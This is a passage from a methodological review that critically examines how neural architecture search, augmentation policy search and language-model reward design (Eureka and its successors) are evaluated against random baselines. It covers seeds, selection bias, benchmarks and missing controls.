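In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) later worked out what the good architectures have in common. They studied the best 5% of more than 50,000 architectures from the DARTS space, produced by random sampling and by more than ten search methods. On average, they could switch off the six least important of an architecture's 16 operations before accuracy dropped noticeably. Of the best architectures, 98.5% contained a residual link, compared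 with about half of random ones, and most of their important operations were separable convolutions, a type of image filter that needs relatively little computation.

Wan and colleagues then drew random architectures that followed two rules: the main cell had to contain residual links, and all its other operations had to be separable convolutions. They trained two of these and nine published cells at full size with the same recipe. The random architectures had 2.27% and 2.29% error, and the published ones had between 2.27% and 2.92%. Engineers had long used both features in hand-designed networks, so the search methods had mostly rediscovered known designs. The two rules came from studying thousands of trained architectures, although Wan and colleagues estimate that about 200 would have revealed most of the pattern.

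### Rankings under a different seed or depth

When candidates are this close, chance strongly affects which one comes first. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, with different seeds. An architecture's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48.

About 74% of all pairs therefore kept their order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a tau of 0.48 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.68. The top architecture of 32 would then keep about two-thirds of its lead over the mean when retrained with a new seed, and would rank about fifth on average. It would still be a good choice, but a claim that it is the best of the 32 would usually be wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend averaging final results over several seeds.

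Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of depth, because many methods search with small networks and then build a larger one from the winning cell. DARTS, for instance, searches with 8 cells and uses 20 in its final CIFAR-10 network. They trained another 32 architectures at both depths. Tau between the two rankings was 0.54, and some architectures moved by up to 18 places.

"NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard" took the tau of 0.54 as evidence that the change of depth is a real problem for search methods. The seed test weakens that conclusion, because changing only the seed gave a tau of 0.48, so 0.54 is no worse than chance variation in training would produce on its own. Separating the two effects would have required training each architecture with several seeds at each depth.

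### AutoAugment and its random rivals

AutoAugment, part of the fullest training recipe, was itself a product of automated search. Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones, so that it learns to ignore such changes. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to choose the alterations. A policy in its search space consists of five pairs of operations, and each operation has a strength and a probability of being applied. With 16 operations to choose from, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities, there are (16 × 10 × 11)^10, or about 2.9 × 10^32, possible policies.

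The search tested about 15,000 policies by training a small network with each one on 4,000 images. For CIFAR-10, this took about 5,000 GPU hours. The final policy combined the five best. A standard network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, had an error of 3.9% with basic augmentation, 3.1% when Cutout was added, and 2.6% with the final policy.

Cubuk and colleagues also tested 20 random policies, which averaged 3.1% error. The best of them averaged 3.0% over five further runs. Error was also 3.0% when the researchers kept the operations that the search had chosen but randomised their strengths and probabilities. The searched policy was therefore clearly better than a random one from the same space, though 20 random policies are far fewer than the 15,000 that the search tested. Cubuk and colleagues saw their main contribution in the approach and the search space, not in the search algorithm, which they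 said they had picked for convenience.

A year later, an overlapping team removed most of the search. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) drew the operations for each image at random, with equal probability, from a list of 14. Only the number of operations and their shared strength were left to tune, which reduced the number of possible policies from about 10^32 to about 100. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) then removed the tuning as well, applying one random operation to each image at a random strength.

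The table compares the three methods on Wide-ResNet-28-10 for the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. Müller and Hutter estimated the search compute, in multiples of one ordinary training run. For the columns marked "same code", they retrained everything themselves, using the published policies.

| Method | Search cost | CIFAR-10, as published | CIFAR-10, same code | CIFAR-100, same code | ImageNet, as published |
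|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 40–800 | 97.4% | 97.31% | 82.91% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | 4–80 | 97.3% | 97.12% | 83.10% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 0 | 97.46% | 97.46% | 83.54% | 78.07% |

On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment and AutoAugment are tied within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment is more accurate, and its accuracy rises to 84.33% with a wider range of augmentation strengths. On a smaller network, Müller and Hutter also tested all 90 combinations of RandAugment's two settings. The best combination reached 96.42%, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% with a single training run.

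The ImageNet column is less reliable because the training recipes differed. AutoAugment's 77.6% is 1.3 points above the 76.3% for standard augmentation, which Cubuk and colleagues took from an earlier paper. When Müller and Hutter trained the same network with standard augmentation, following AutoAugment's recipe closely, they got 77.20%. Much of the 1.3 points may therefore have come from the recipe. Recipe differences may also account for much of TrivialAugment's apparent lead over AutoAugment.

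Random policies did badly in the AutoAugment experiments, while random augmentation later did well, probably because it gives the network far more variety. A random AutoAugment policy is drawn once, and the network then sees the same few combinations, at the same strengths, throughout training. TrivialAugment makes a new draw for every image. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) likewise takes RandAugment's success as evidence that diverse operations matter more than a sophisticated search. Comparing a search only with random draws from its own space would not have revealed this, because that comparison leaves out the simpler method that matched the search.

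AutoAugment kept an advantage in some cases. On the reduced CIFAR-10 set of 4,000 images, which was used in its search, it reached 87.7%, compared with 86.8% for RandAugment. On the full dataset, the lead shrank to 0.1 points. RandAugment's developers found that larger networks and larger datasets need stronger distortions, so a policy tuned on a small version of the task is too weak for the full one. AutoAugment also stayed 0.2 to 0.3 points ahead in object detection, where it had extra operations designed for the task. TrivialAugment does not work for object detection without tuning. Work on augmentation without a search has continued for image classification, and *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) reached 78.31% on ImageNet by adjusting the distortions to the difficulty of each image.

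### Narrow and wide search spaces

These results don't show that search methods fail in general, because in a space where the best of 214 random candidates is half a point above the average, even a perfect method could gain little.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched a space where good candidates are rare. Its method built whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations instead of arranging ready-made layers. Even for a trivial task, good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10^12. At that rate, random search would need about 3 × 10^12 draws for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take a single processor core almost ten years at 10,000 algorithms per second. Random search made too little progress in this space, but evolution found simple neural networks and the standard method for training them.

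However, a wider space does not guarantee that a search method will do well. *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that enlarging the space did not help DARTS and two other methods, and sometimes made their results worse. Newer systems can also search spaces where good candidates are common. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), evolution and random search used the same space and training recipe, and each won on three tasks, which the paper attributes to the many strong candidates in the space.

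Yang and colleagues propose a simple check of a search space: drawing some candidates at random and reporting the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Applied to reward functions, the same check would show whether random rewards from the space already train good agents.

Narrow search spaces also limit what a search can discover. Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) point out in *einspace* that NAS did not produce the shift from convolutional networks to transformers, partly because its search spaces rarely allowed such a change. They built a much broader space from basic operations. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) extended it to models that predict the next item in a sequence.

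Woehrle and colleagues ran three evolutionary searches from scratch, each testing 1,000 candidates. On six artificial tasks, one search reached an average accuracy of 84%, matching the hand-designed Mamba and close to the transformer's 88%, but the other two reached only 66% and 65%. On language, the searched models matched the transformer on a small collection of Shakespeare's plays but did far worse on a larger set of children's stories, with a perplexity of 18.4 against 9.0. The experiments had no random-search baseline, so they do not show how much evolution contributed.

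Wide search spaces also contain more candidates that score well for the wrong reasons. While Woehrle and colleagues were building theirs, bugs in the code allowed certain combinations of operations to leak upcoming items into the model's input. The evolutionary search exploited these bugs every time, which is how the researchers discovered them. They then added an automatic check that hides the rest of the sequence and confirms that the prediction stays the same.

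## Checklists and precomputed benchmarks: where search did beat random choice

After the 2019 critiques, NAS researchers still could not compare published results fairly, and most lacked the computing resources for the repeated experiments that would have settled the matter. Lindauer and Hutter addressed the first problem with a checklist of 14 practices. Other groups addressed the second by training every network in a small search space in advance and publishing the results as a table. Researchers could then use the table to rerun a search hundreds of times, and the reruns showed that several search methods do beat random search.

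### The checklist

| Practice | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Release the training code | Crediting the architecture with gains from the recipe |
| Release the search code | Hidden settings that nobody else can check |
| Release it now, even if it is untidy | Promised code that never appears |
| Compare methods on the same search space, data split and training code | Ranking methods by figures from different recipes |
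| Change one component at a time | Crediting the wrong part of a method |
| Pick the final architecture in the same way for every method | Setting one method's only result against the best of another's thousands |
| Plot performance against compute | Overlooking a simple method that does as well in the same time |
| Include random sampling and random search | Crediting the search with the quality of the space |
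| Repeat runs with different seeds | Reporting a lucky run |
| Use precomputed benchmarks where possible | Skipping repeats because they are expensive |
| Control hardware, running time and software versions | Differences that have nothing to do with the method |
| Report any tuning of the method's own settings | Leaving tuning out of the search budget |
| Report compute for the whole process | Counting one search when the method needs several |
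| Report every detail of the set-up | Mistaking a faster processor for a faster method |

The search budget is especially easy to understate. DARTS, for example, runs k searches, briefly trains the k architectures they return, and keeps the best. Lindauer and Hutter count the total time for such a method as k × (T_search + T_valid), where T_search is the time for one search and T_valid is the time to test one of the returned architectures. Four one-day searches with half a day of testing each therefore take six days, rather than the one day a single search takes.

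The budget should also include tuning, as Yang and colleagues argued. Lindauer and Hutter add that if a method needs new settings for every dataset, it only replaces designing networks by hand with tuning the search by hand.

They also wrote that any five recent NAS papers would very likely contain most of these errors. Later papers have followed the checklist unevenly. White, Nolen and Savani (2020) released their code for *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* and went through the checklist in an appendix. Two years later, White, Safari and colleagues were still urging researchers to do the same. In *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) compare two families of methods using performance figures from existing studies, which the checklist warns against, and conclude that one family is generally more accurate and efficient.

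### How a precomputed benchmark works

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) published the first such table, which covers the 423,624 image networks that Yu and colleagues used in their test. The networks classify CIFAR-10 images and differ only in their cell. A cell has up to five operations between its input and output, joined by at most nine connections. Each operation is one of two convolution filters or a pooling step. Ying and colleagues trained every network three times, with different seeds, at each of four training lengths from 4 to 108 epochs. The roughly 5 million training runs took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

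To replay a search, a program lets the method propose a cell, then looks up the cell's validation accuracy instead of training it. The program picks one of the three runs at random, to imitate the randomness of a single run, and adds the recorded training time to a simulated clock. When the time is up, the method returns the cell with the best validation score, and the researchers look up that cell's average test accuracy. Ying and colleagues replayed seven methods 500 times each, which would have taken over 900 TPU years without the table.

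Methods compared on a precomputed benchmark all use the same search space and training recipe, so neither can explain a difference in results. However, the benchmark's table of results can't replace the search phase of ENAS or DARTS, which have to train their shared weights.

*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) extended the idea to three image datasets. It covers 15,625 cells, each with results from three seeds per dataset. The DARTS space has 10^18 architectures, far too many for a table, so another benchmark, NAS-Bench-301, uses a model fitted to about 60,000 trained architectures to predict the accuracy of the rest. Researchers still use the two tables as test problems, for example in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025).

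### Results against random search

In the replays by Ying and colleagues, the best methods were regularised evolution, which drops the oldest network from its population instead of the worst, and two methods that fit a statistical model to past scores. All three overtook random search after about 25 architectures, reached its final accuracy about five times faster, and kept improving. A third model-based method did no better than random search. The comparison somewhat favours the search methods, because Ying and colleagues tuned nearly all of them on the same table, while random search has no settings to tune.

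Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, added a learned predictor. They trained 172 random networks and used the results to teach a small neural network to predict accuracy from a cell's structure. They then trained only the networks with the highest predicted accuracy and kept the one with the best validation score. The table gives averages over 600 runs of each search.

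| Method | Networks trained | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% | 0.25 |
| Regularised evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% | 0.26 |
| Regularised evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% | – |
| Learned predictor | about 220 | 94.04% | – |
| Learned predictor | about 1,000 | close to 94.18% | – |
| Choice from all validation scores | 423,624 | 94.18% | 0.07 |

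The last row is a practical upper limit, the result of getting one validation score for every network and picking the highest. The best network in the table has a test accuracy of 94.32%, but because validation scores are noisy, a different network usually scores highest.

Random search fell 0.52 points short of this limit, and evolution closed about 60% of the gap with the same number of networks. Over 600 runs, chance cannot explain a difference of that size. But comparing a single run of each method could easily mislead, because random search would come out ahead about one time in five if the results follow a normal distribution.

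The predictor's advantage is even larger, since it matched 5,000 steps of evolution with about 220 trained networks. That figure may slightly overstate the advantage, because Wen and colleagues had tried several sizes for the initial random sample on this same table. But their method also clearly beat random search on ImageNet, in a space of about 6.6 × 10^17 networks.

Search methods that build on their best cells work because similar cells tend to have similar accuracy. Ying and colleagues found only 11 other cells with accuracy within two standard errors of the best one, so 2,000 random draws have about a 5.5% chance of including any of these 12. But more than a third of the space lies within six small changes of a top cell, where a change means swapping one operation or adding or removing one connection. Accuracy remains correlated over about that distance, so it can guide these methods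 toward a top cell.

White, Nolen and Savani tested a simple local search. It starts from a random cell, tests every cell that differs by one change, moves to the best one, and repeats until no change helps. They gave it and four other methods, including random search and evolution, 300 evaluations each and averaged the results over 200 trials. On NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, local search did about as well as a standard model-based method when each score came from a single run. When they averaged the available scores for each cell to reduce noise, local search beat all the others.

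White, Nolen and Savani started local search from every cell in NAS-Bench-201. The search reached the best cell from 47.4% of the starts when it used scores averaged over several training runs, but from only 6.7% when it used single-run scores. Each search tests roughly 130 cells, and 130 random draws would include the best cell less than 1% of the time. In a real search, averaging three runs would triple the compute for each candidate, so they suggest making training less noisy. Their result also means a complicated search method needs to beat local search as well as random search.

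### Larger and more varied spaces

Search methods can help most where good candidates are rare, as in AutoML-Zero, and enlarging a search space can make them rarer. If a designer adds a choice with ten options, only one of which is good, the share of good candidates falls to a tenth of what it was, and random search needs about ten times as many draws for the same chance of success. A method that varies one choice at a time can find the good option with at most nine extra tests, if the option's value doesn't depend on the other choices.

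In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that a weight-sharing method called TuNAS beat random search by 1% in one image-classification space and by 2% in an enlarged version of it. In a third space, which was even larger and had worse networks on average, random search improved when its sample increased from 20 networks to 50. TuNAS also improved when it ran for longer, and it still used less compute than the larger random search.

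*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* collects published results on seven unusual classification tasks. On six of them, random search did worse in einspace, the much broader space by Ericsson and colleagues, than in the DARTS space. On AddNIST, where a network has to add three handwritten digits, random search had 33.0% error in einspace and 2.9% in the DARTS space. The figures come from different papers, so the comparison is rough.

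Evolution from scratch in einspace beat random search on three tasks, lost on three and tied on one when both used 1,000 evaluations. When evolution started from a mix of existing networks, it beat random search on all seven tasks with 500 evaluations. A random einspace network had about 90% error on AddNIST, where guessing would give 95%, so evolution from scratch probably had little to build on. The existing networks contained knowledge that random search did not use, so the seven wins are not evidence for evolution alone.

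### A search space built by language models

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* also introduced AgentNAS, in which language-model agents build the search space. The agents propose and test up to 160 networks for a task, then turn the best one into a template with up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable parts. Regularised evolution then searches the combinations with another 160 evaluations.

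The table shows the results for this space, where evolution and random search each did better on three tasks. Errors are in percent, except for Darcy Flow, a physics task with its own error measure. The last column comes from ten repeats of the entire process, including the construction of the space.

| Task | Random search, one run | Evolution, one run | Evolution, average of ten runs ± standard deviation |
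|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 43.96 | 38.71 | 45.21 ± 3.93 |
| CIFARTile | 11.28 | 8.48 | 9.09 ± 3.35 |
| Chesseract | 33.51 | 31.39 | 34.59 ± 2.82 |
| NinaPro | 7.28 | 8.04 | 8.21 ± 1.46 |
| Darcy Flow (× 10⁻³) | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.57 ± 1.99 |
| Language | 0.46 | 0.49 | 2.10 ± 1.50 |

The even score is weak evidence of which method is better, because on five of the six tasks the difference between the single runs is smaller than the standard deviation across repeats. Using evolution's ten-run averages instead would put random search ahead on five tasks, but that comparison isn't fair either, because each repeat used a different search space. A proper test would run both methods in all ten spaces.

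The search space made a much larger difference. On Language, random search had 0.46% error after 160 evaluations in the agents' space and 12.99% after 1,000 in einspace. On CIFARTile, the figures were 11.28% and 69.10%. Some of this gap may come from the training recipe, which the agents also chose. When the researchers retrained the AgentNAS networks with einspace's recipe, the networks still beat those that evolution had found in einspace on four of six tasks.

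AgentNAS follows much of the checklist. It includes random search, controls for the training recipe and a list of costs, which came to $988 for the 17 main runs. But its main results come from one run per task, and nearly all the figures for rival methods are taken from other papers. Of the six tasks with ten repeats, evolution significantly improved on the agents' own best network in only three.

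### Overfitting to the benchmarks

A shared benchmark can distort research if everyone develops methods on it. Lindauer and Hutter noted that CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank still dominated after more than 300 NAS papers, and compared this to testing on a training set of two examples. White, Safari and colleagues give the same warning about precomputed benchmarks and recommend using many different ones. They also report that tuned settings often do not transfer. Yang and colleagues had already suspected this of methods tuned on CIFAR-10.

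To check whether their conclusions would generalise, Ying and colleagues repeated a comparison of random search and two forms of evolution on the 64,500 smallest cells in their table. The three methods finished in the same order as on the full set. This suggests the order may hold for search spaces of different sizes, but it doesn't show that it would hold for other kinds of space, since the small set is part of the large one.

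Many of the benchmarks are also easy. According to Lindauer and Hutter, random search often comes within 0.5% of the best possible result. They asked for benchmarks in which the best architectures are far better than anything random search finds.

### A counterpart for reward search

A table for reward search would list a fixed set of reward functions and the fitness of agents trained on each. Singh and colleagues in effect computed a small one in 2009 by testing all 3,240 rewards in their grid world. A benchmark for current methods would need harder tasks, a published learning algorithm with fixed settings, and several seeds per reward. It would also need results on held-out tasks and a search space in which good rewards are rare.

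A large laboratory could supply the compute. If one training run took two hours, testing 15,625 rewards with ten seeds each would take about 36 years of processor time, around a third of what NAS-Bench-101 used. Each additional task or learning algorithm would add about another 36 years.

Rewards written as free-form code are harder to cover, because a language model can always write one that is not in the table. The developers could restrict methods to a fixed set of building blocks, or train a model to predict fitness from the code, as NAS-Bench-301 does with accuracy. Such a model might be least reliable for unusual rewards, which are the ones discovery claims are about. Researchers could use a table of fitness scores to test claims about the found reward and the search, but they could test claims about intent only if the benchmark also included recordings of what the trained agents did.

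## Reward functions written by language models: Eureka and its successors

In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions as short Python programs. They reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average gain of 52%. Several later systems also have a language model write and revise rewards, but change how it uses past results.

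### How Eureka searches

Eureka starts from a short description of the task, a fitness function, and the part of the simulator's code that defines what a reward can measure, such as positions and speeds. As in the reward design problem, a candidate's score is the fitness of an agent trained on it. One search has five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the description and the code, then writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some of them crash, but at least one of the 16 ran in every environment.
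2. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains an agent once on each working reward, and the fitness function scores the agents.
3. A program summarises how training went under the best reward. The summary lists the agent's fitness and the value of each term in the reward at regular points during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, the summary and some general advice, such as to rescale or drop a term whose value hardly changed. It then writes 16 revised rewards.
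5. The cycle repeats until the search has had five rounds and produced 80 rewards. Eureka returns the one with the highest score.

One of the shortest rewards came from a task in which a simulated five-fingered hand turns a cube to a target orientation. The simulator describes an orientation by four numbers. If q stands for the cube's four numbers and g for the target's, the product q·g equals 1 when they match. GPT-4's first reward was

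d = |q·g − 1| / 2, reward = exp(−20d).

The reward is 1 at the target and falls to 0.14 when d reaches 0.1. Fitness on this task is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row, and it peaked at 9.29 during training. GPT-4 then kept this term and subtracted what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For a cube spinning at speed v, the penalty is exp(−10(v − 5)) when v is above 5, and zero otherwise. The new reward scored 10.43.

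The penalty does almost the opposite of what GPT-4 described. It is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so a hand that spins the cube very fast loses almost nothing. The higher score may have been luck, since each reward had only one training run. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained agents on this task with five seeds per reward, and the scores for each reward typically had a standard deviation of about 1. With that much variation, a difference of 1.14 between two single runs could easily arise by chance.

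### What the 83% and the 52% measure

Nine of the 29 tasks come from the Isaac Gym simulator, such as running or opening a cabinet, and the other 20 require two robot hands. For each task, Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward with the benchmark's own, written by the researchers who designed the task. Eureka matched or beat this human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure appears to count ties as wins.

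The 52% is an average of normalised scores. For each task, the score is

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the result of training an agent directly on the fitness function. The human reward scores 1 by definition. Because a few tasks gave extreme values, Ma and colleagues limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit is a cautious choice, since it lowers the average. Even so, a minority of tasks could account for most of the gain. Eight tasks at the limit would be enough to produce an average gain of 55%, even if Eureka only tied with the human reward on the other 21.

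### Four hundred candidates against one

Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, each with 80 candidates. According to an appendix, every experiment but one reports the best of the five searches. The published score for a task is therefore that of the best of 400 candidates, while the human score comes from a single reward. How much trial and error went into the human rewards is unknown, but at least some were easy to improve. In a task where a robot pours from a kettle into a bucket, the human reward led to a success rate of 11%. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka that reward as a starting point, one round of revision produced a reward with a 91% success rate.

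Eureka's claim about the reward it finds is therefore that the best of 400 candidates usually beats one existing reward. That is useful to anyone who needs a working robot, but it does not show that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert would with the same 400 training runs and feedback.

Eureka also used its fitness function to select candidates during the search, included it in the feedback to GPT-4, and used it to compute the final score. The human designers may have wanted things that this function doesn't measure. In the humanoid running task, for example, fitness is forward speed alone, so a reward that also encouraged a steady gait could score lower even if it did exactly what its designer intended.

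The scoring rule may also have favoured Eureka slightly. Ma and colleagues saved each agent at ten points during training and counted only its best score. They did the same for every method, but taking the best score helps a method more when its training curves are uneven. On the two-handed tasks, the curves under Eureka's rewards were, on average, less smooth than those under the human rewards. If an agent's true performance had levelled off and its ten scores varied independently around that level, the best score would exceed that level by about 1.5 standard deviations.

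The key experiment on the value of the search compared Eureka with a version that had no revision. That version kept the best of 32 first-round rewards written by GPT-4. Eureka did better with the same number of candidates, 16 in the first round and 16 revisions. Ma and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary search was "indispensable" to the final result. But a full search has 80 candidates, and they did not test 80 first-round rewards. Revision may well have kept its advantage at 80 candidates, since each round can build on a better reward than the last, but the size of that advantage is unknown. The missing control was feasible, since one complete search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

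### Points in Eureka's favour

Selection bias is a smaller problem than the number 400 suggests, because Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward and averaged their scores. Retraining removes most of the luck that helped a reward win its own search. Some bias remains if they compared the five finalists after retraining and reported the best average. With five equally good finalists, that average would be too high by about half the standard deviation of a single run. This bias could turn a near-tie into a win but could not produce a jump from 11% to 91%.

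The learning algorithm favoured the human side. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' existing settings for PPO, which their developers had tuned to work well with the human rewards. Eureka's rewards had to succeed under settings chosen for a competitor. (Whether a reward keeps its advantage under a different learner is a separate question.)

Some of the ablations were also well matched. An earlier system called L2R has a language model fill in a template, which it then turns into calls to ready-made reward terms. Ma and colleagues built many of these terms from the human rewards, which favoured L2R, and allowed it 16 candidates per search. Eureka already outperformed L2R after its first round of 16, before it had revised anything, so the advantage came from letting the model write free-form code. When Ma and colleagues replaced the training summaries with fitness scores alone, Eureka's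 average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. This was the only experiment in which they averaged over searches instead of taking the best one, so a single lucky search could not determine the result.

GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised the answers, since both benchmarks came out around or after its training data cutoff. Many of its rewards also correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but scored higher than the human ones.

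Eureka's most striking result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, does not depend on a comparison with human rewards. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to train the hand first to turn the pen to random orientations, and then to follow the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. The resulting agent spun the pen for many cycles in a row, whereas agents trained on only one stage could not complete a single cycle. Selection effects can exaggerate a success rate, but they cannot account for this repeated spinning.

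### Ten searches per task

Ma and colleagues' best-of-five results are a poor guide to what a single run of Eureka will produce. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) provide better evidence in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, which introduces LEARN-Opt, a related system that needs neither the simulator's code nor a fitness function. Its language models read a description of the robot and the task, write their own measures of success, and vote on which candidate did best.

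Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks. Every search had 40 candidates and used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. They then trained new agents on each search's final reward with four seeds that the search had not used. The table gives the results on those seeds, measured with metrics the researchers defined themselves.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, mean of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, mean of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
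|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angle error × 10⁻³ (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Each system's best search beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, but its average across searches did not beat it on any, even though each search had already chosen its final reward from 40 candidates. Someone who ran either system once on these tasks should therefore have expected a worse reward than the one that came with the simulator.

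The best-of-ten columns are slightly too favourable because Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best search using the same four seeds they report. Eureka's lead of 0.11 on the humanoid task is too small to mean much, since the score under that reward varied by 0.60 between seeds. LEARN-Opt's lead of about 1.0 on the ant task is more convincing.

A stronger language model might improve the averages, and Cardenoso and Caarls traced Eureka's failure on the cabinet task to a gap between the task description and the code that Eureka received. But results varied widely between searches elsewhere too. Eureka's ten results on the ant task had a standard deviation of 2.17, more than a quarter of its best result.

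A third version of the experiment shows selection bias within a search. Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt a predefined fitness measure, like the one Eureka uses, and again ran ten searches per task. On the ant task, the final rewards averaged 8.12 with the training seed used in the search, about 15% above the original reward. On the four new seeds they averaged 7.01, level with the original, so reporting only the search seed would have overstated the improvement.

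Eureka's results differed from this pattern. On three of the five tasks, its rewards did better on the new seeds than on the search seed. Selection bias cannot explain that improvement, so the single search seed may have been unusually hard for Eureka's agents.

The predefined measure also helped the search. With it, LEARN-Opt's average on new seeds rose from 5.30 to 7.01 on the ant task, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The success of a reward search may therefore depend largely on the fitness function, which people usually write.

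### RF-Agent and the cabinet task

After Eureka, researchers concentrated on making better use of past candidate reward functions. Gao and colleagues' system, RF-Agent, arranges them in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. It picks a branch by combining the scores achieved there, a bonus for branches it has explored little, and the language model's estimate of how promising a reward is. The model then revises the reward in one of five ways, such as adjusting its weights or borrowing terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree.

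RF-Agent and Eureka each tested 80 candidates per task in Isaac Gym and 512 on ten two-handed tasks. Gao and colleagues trained agents with five seeds on each final reward. In Isaac Gym they used the same normalised score as Ma and colleagues, but apparently without the upper limit of 3, since the published averages can be reproduced only without it.

The cabinet task has an outsized effect on these averages. The human reward scored 0.11 on it and the sparse reward 0.04. The normalised score divides a reward's gain over the sparse reward by that difference of 0.07, so a reward that opens the cabinet 79% of the time scores nearly 11. The last column below shows the averages without the cabinet task, recalculated from the published task scores.

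| System and language model | Average, all seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent's lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.68 to 0.15 with GPT-4o but remains substantial, at 0.42, with the smaller model. Tree search therefore seems to help most when the language model is weak. Changing Eureka's language model made more difference than replacing Eureka with RF-Agent under GPT-4o. Similarly, training recipes often mattered more than search methods in NAS.

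Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with the human-written and sparse rewards, Eureka, and an evolutionary method called REvolve. They did not test repeatedly asking the language model for a first draft, so the experiment ranks the search methods but does not show how much any of them improves on plain sampling.

### Six search methods with the same budget

Li and colleagues gave the language model more control. In their system, ARBO, the model works as an agent with access to a folder containing its own notes and every past candidate reward, along with each candidate's score, training curves and error messages. The agent chooses what to read before it writes the next batch, and a fixed schedule determines when it refines its best reward and when it starts afresh.

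Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other systems on ten two-handed tasks. All six used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and tested up to 128 candidates per task.

| System | Average success rate | Input tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 | 177,000 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 3,900 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 19,200 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 10,800 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 3,900 |
| R* | 0.640 | 3,400 |

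Eureka, the oldest of the six, came second, ahead of RF-Agent, which had beaten it in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The two studies used different language models and budgets, so both results could be right. In each study, however, the researchers' own system came first.

It is uncertain whether Eureka or RF-Agent is better, since Eureka did better on six tasks and RF-Agent on four. ARBO's lead over Eureka is more consistent, with nine wins and one tie. If ARBO and Eureka were equally good, one of them would win all nine untied tasks less than 1% of the time.

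The scores are probably too high. Every search trained its agents with seed 0, and the table reports the best score found with that seed. Li and colleagues also trained new agents on the winning rewards with seeds 1 to 5, but used them only for the training curves in an appendix. They report one search per system and task, although the ten-search experiments by Cardenoso and Caarls had shown how much results can vary between searches. In another experiment, on running a power grid, Li and colleagues describe the 16 test scenarios as held out. But the search chose its winner by its average score on those same scenarios, so they are not a held-out test in the usual sense.

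In logged runs of tree search on seven tasks, Li and colleagues also found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt. They consider this a waste of information, since a failed reward can show what to avoid. With plain sampling, only about five of 128 candidates would be expected to set a new best score, and the other 96% would go unused. Tree search made fair use of its history by comparison. But more than three quarters of its candidates contributed no more to the later search than discarded random draws would have, which makes the lack of a plain-sampling baseline a more serious omission.

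ARBO's experiments did not include that baseline either. The closest was a version in which the agent was told to start afresh in every round but could still read its earlier results. Training one candidate took about an hour on average, so plain sampling with 128 candidates would have taken about as much training time as any of the five rival systems in the table.

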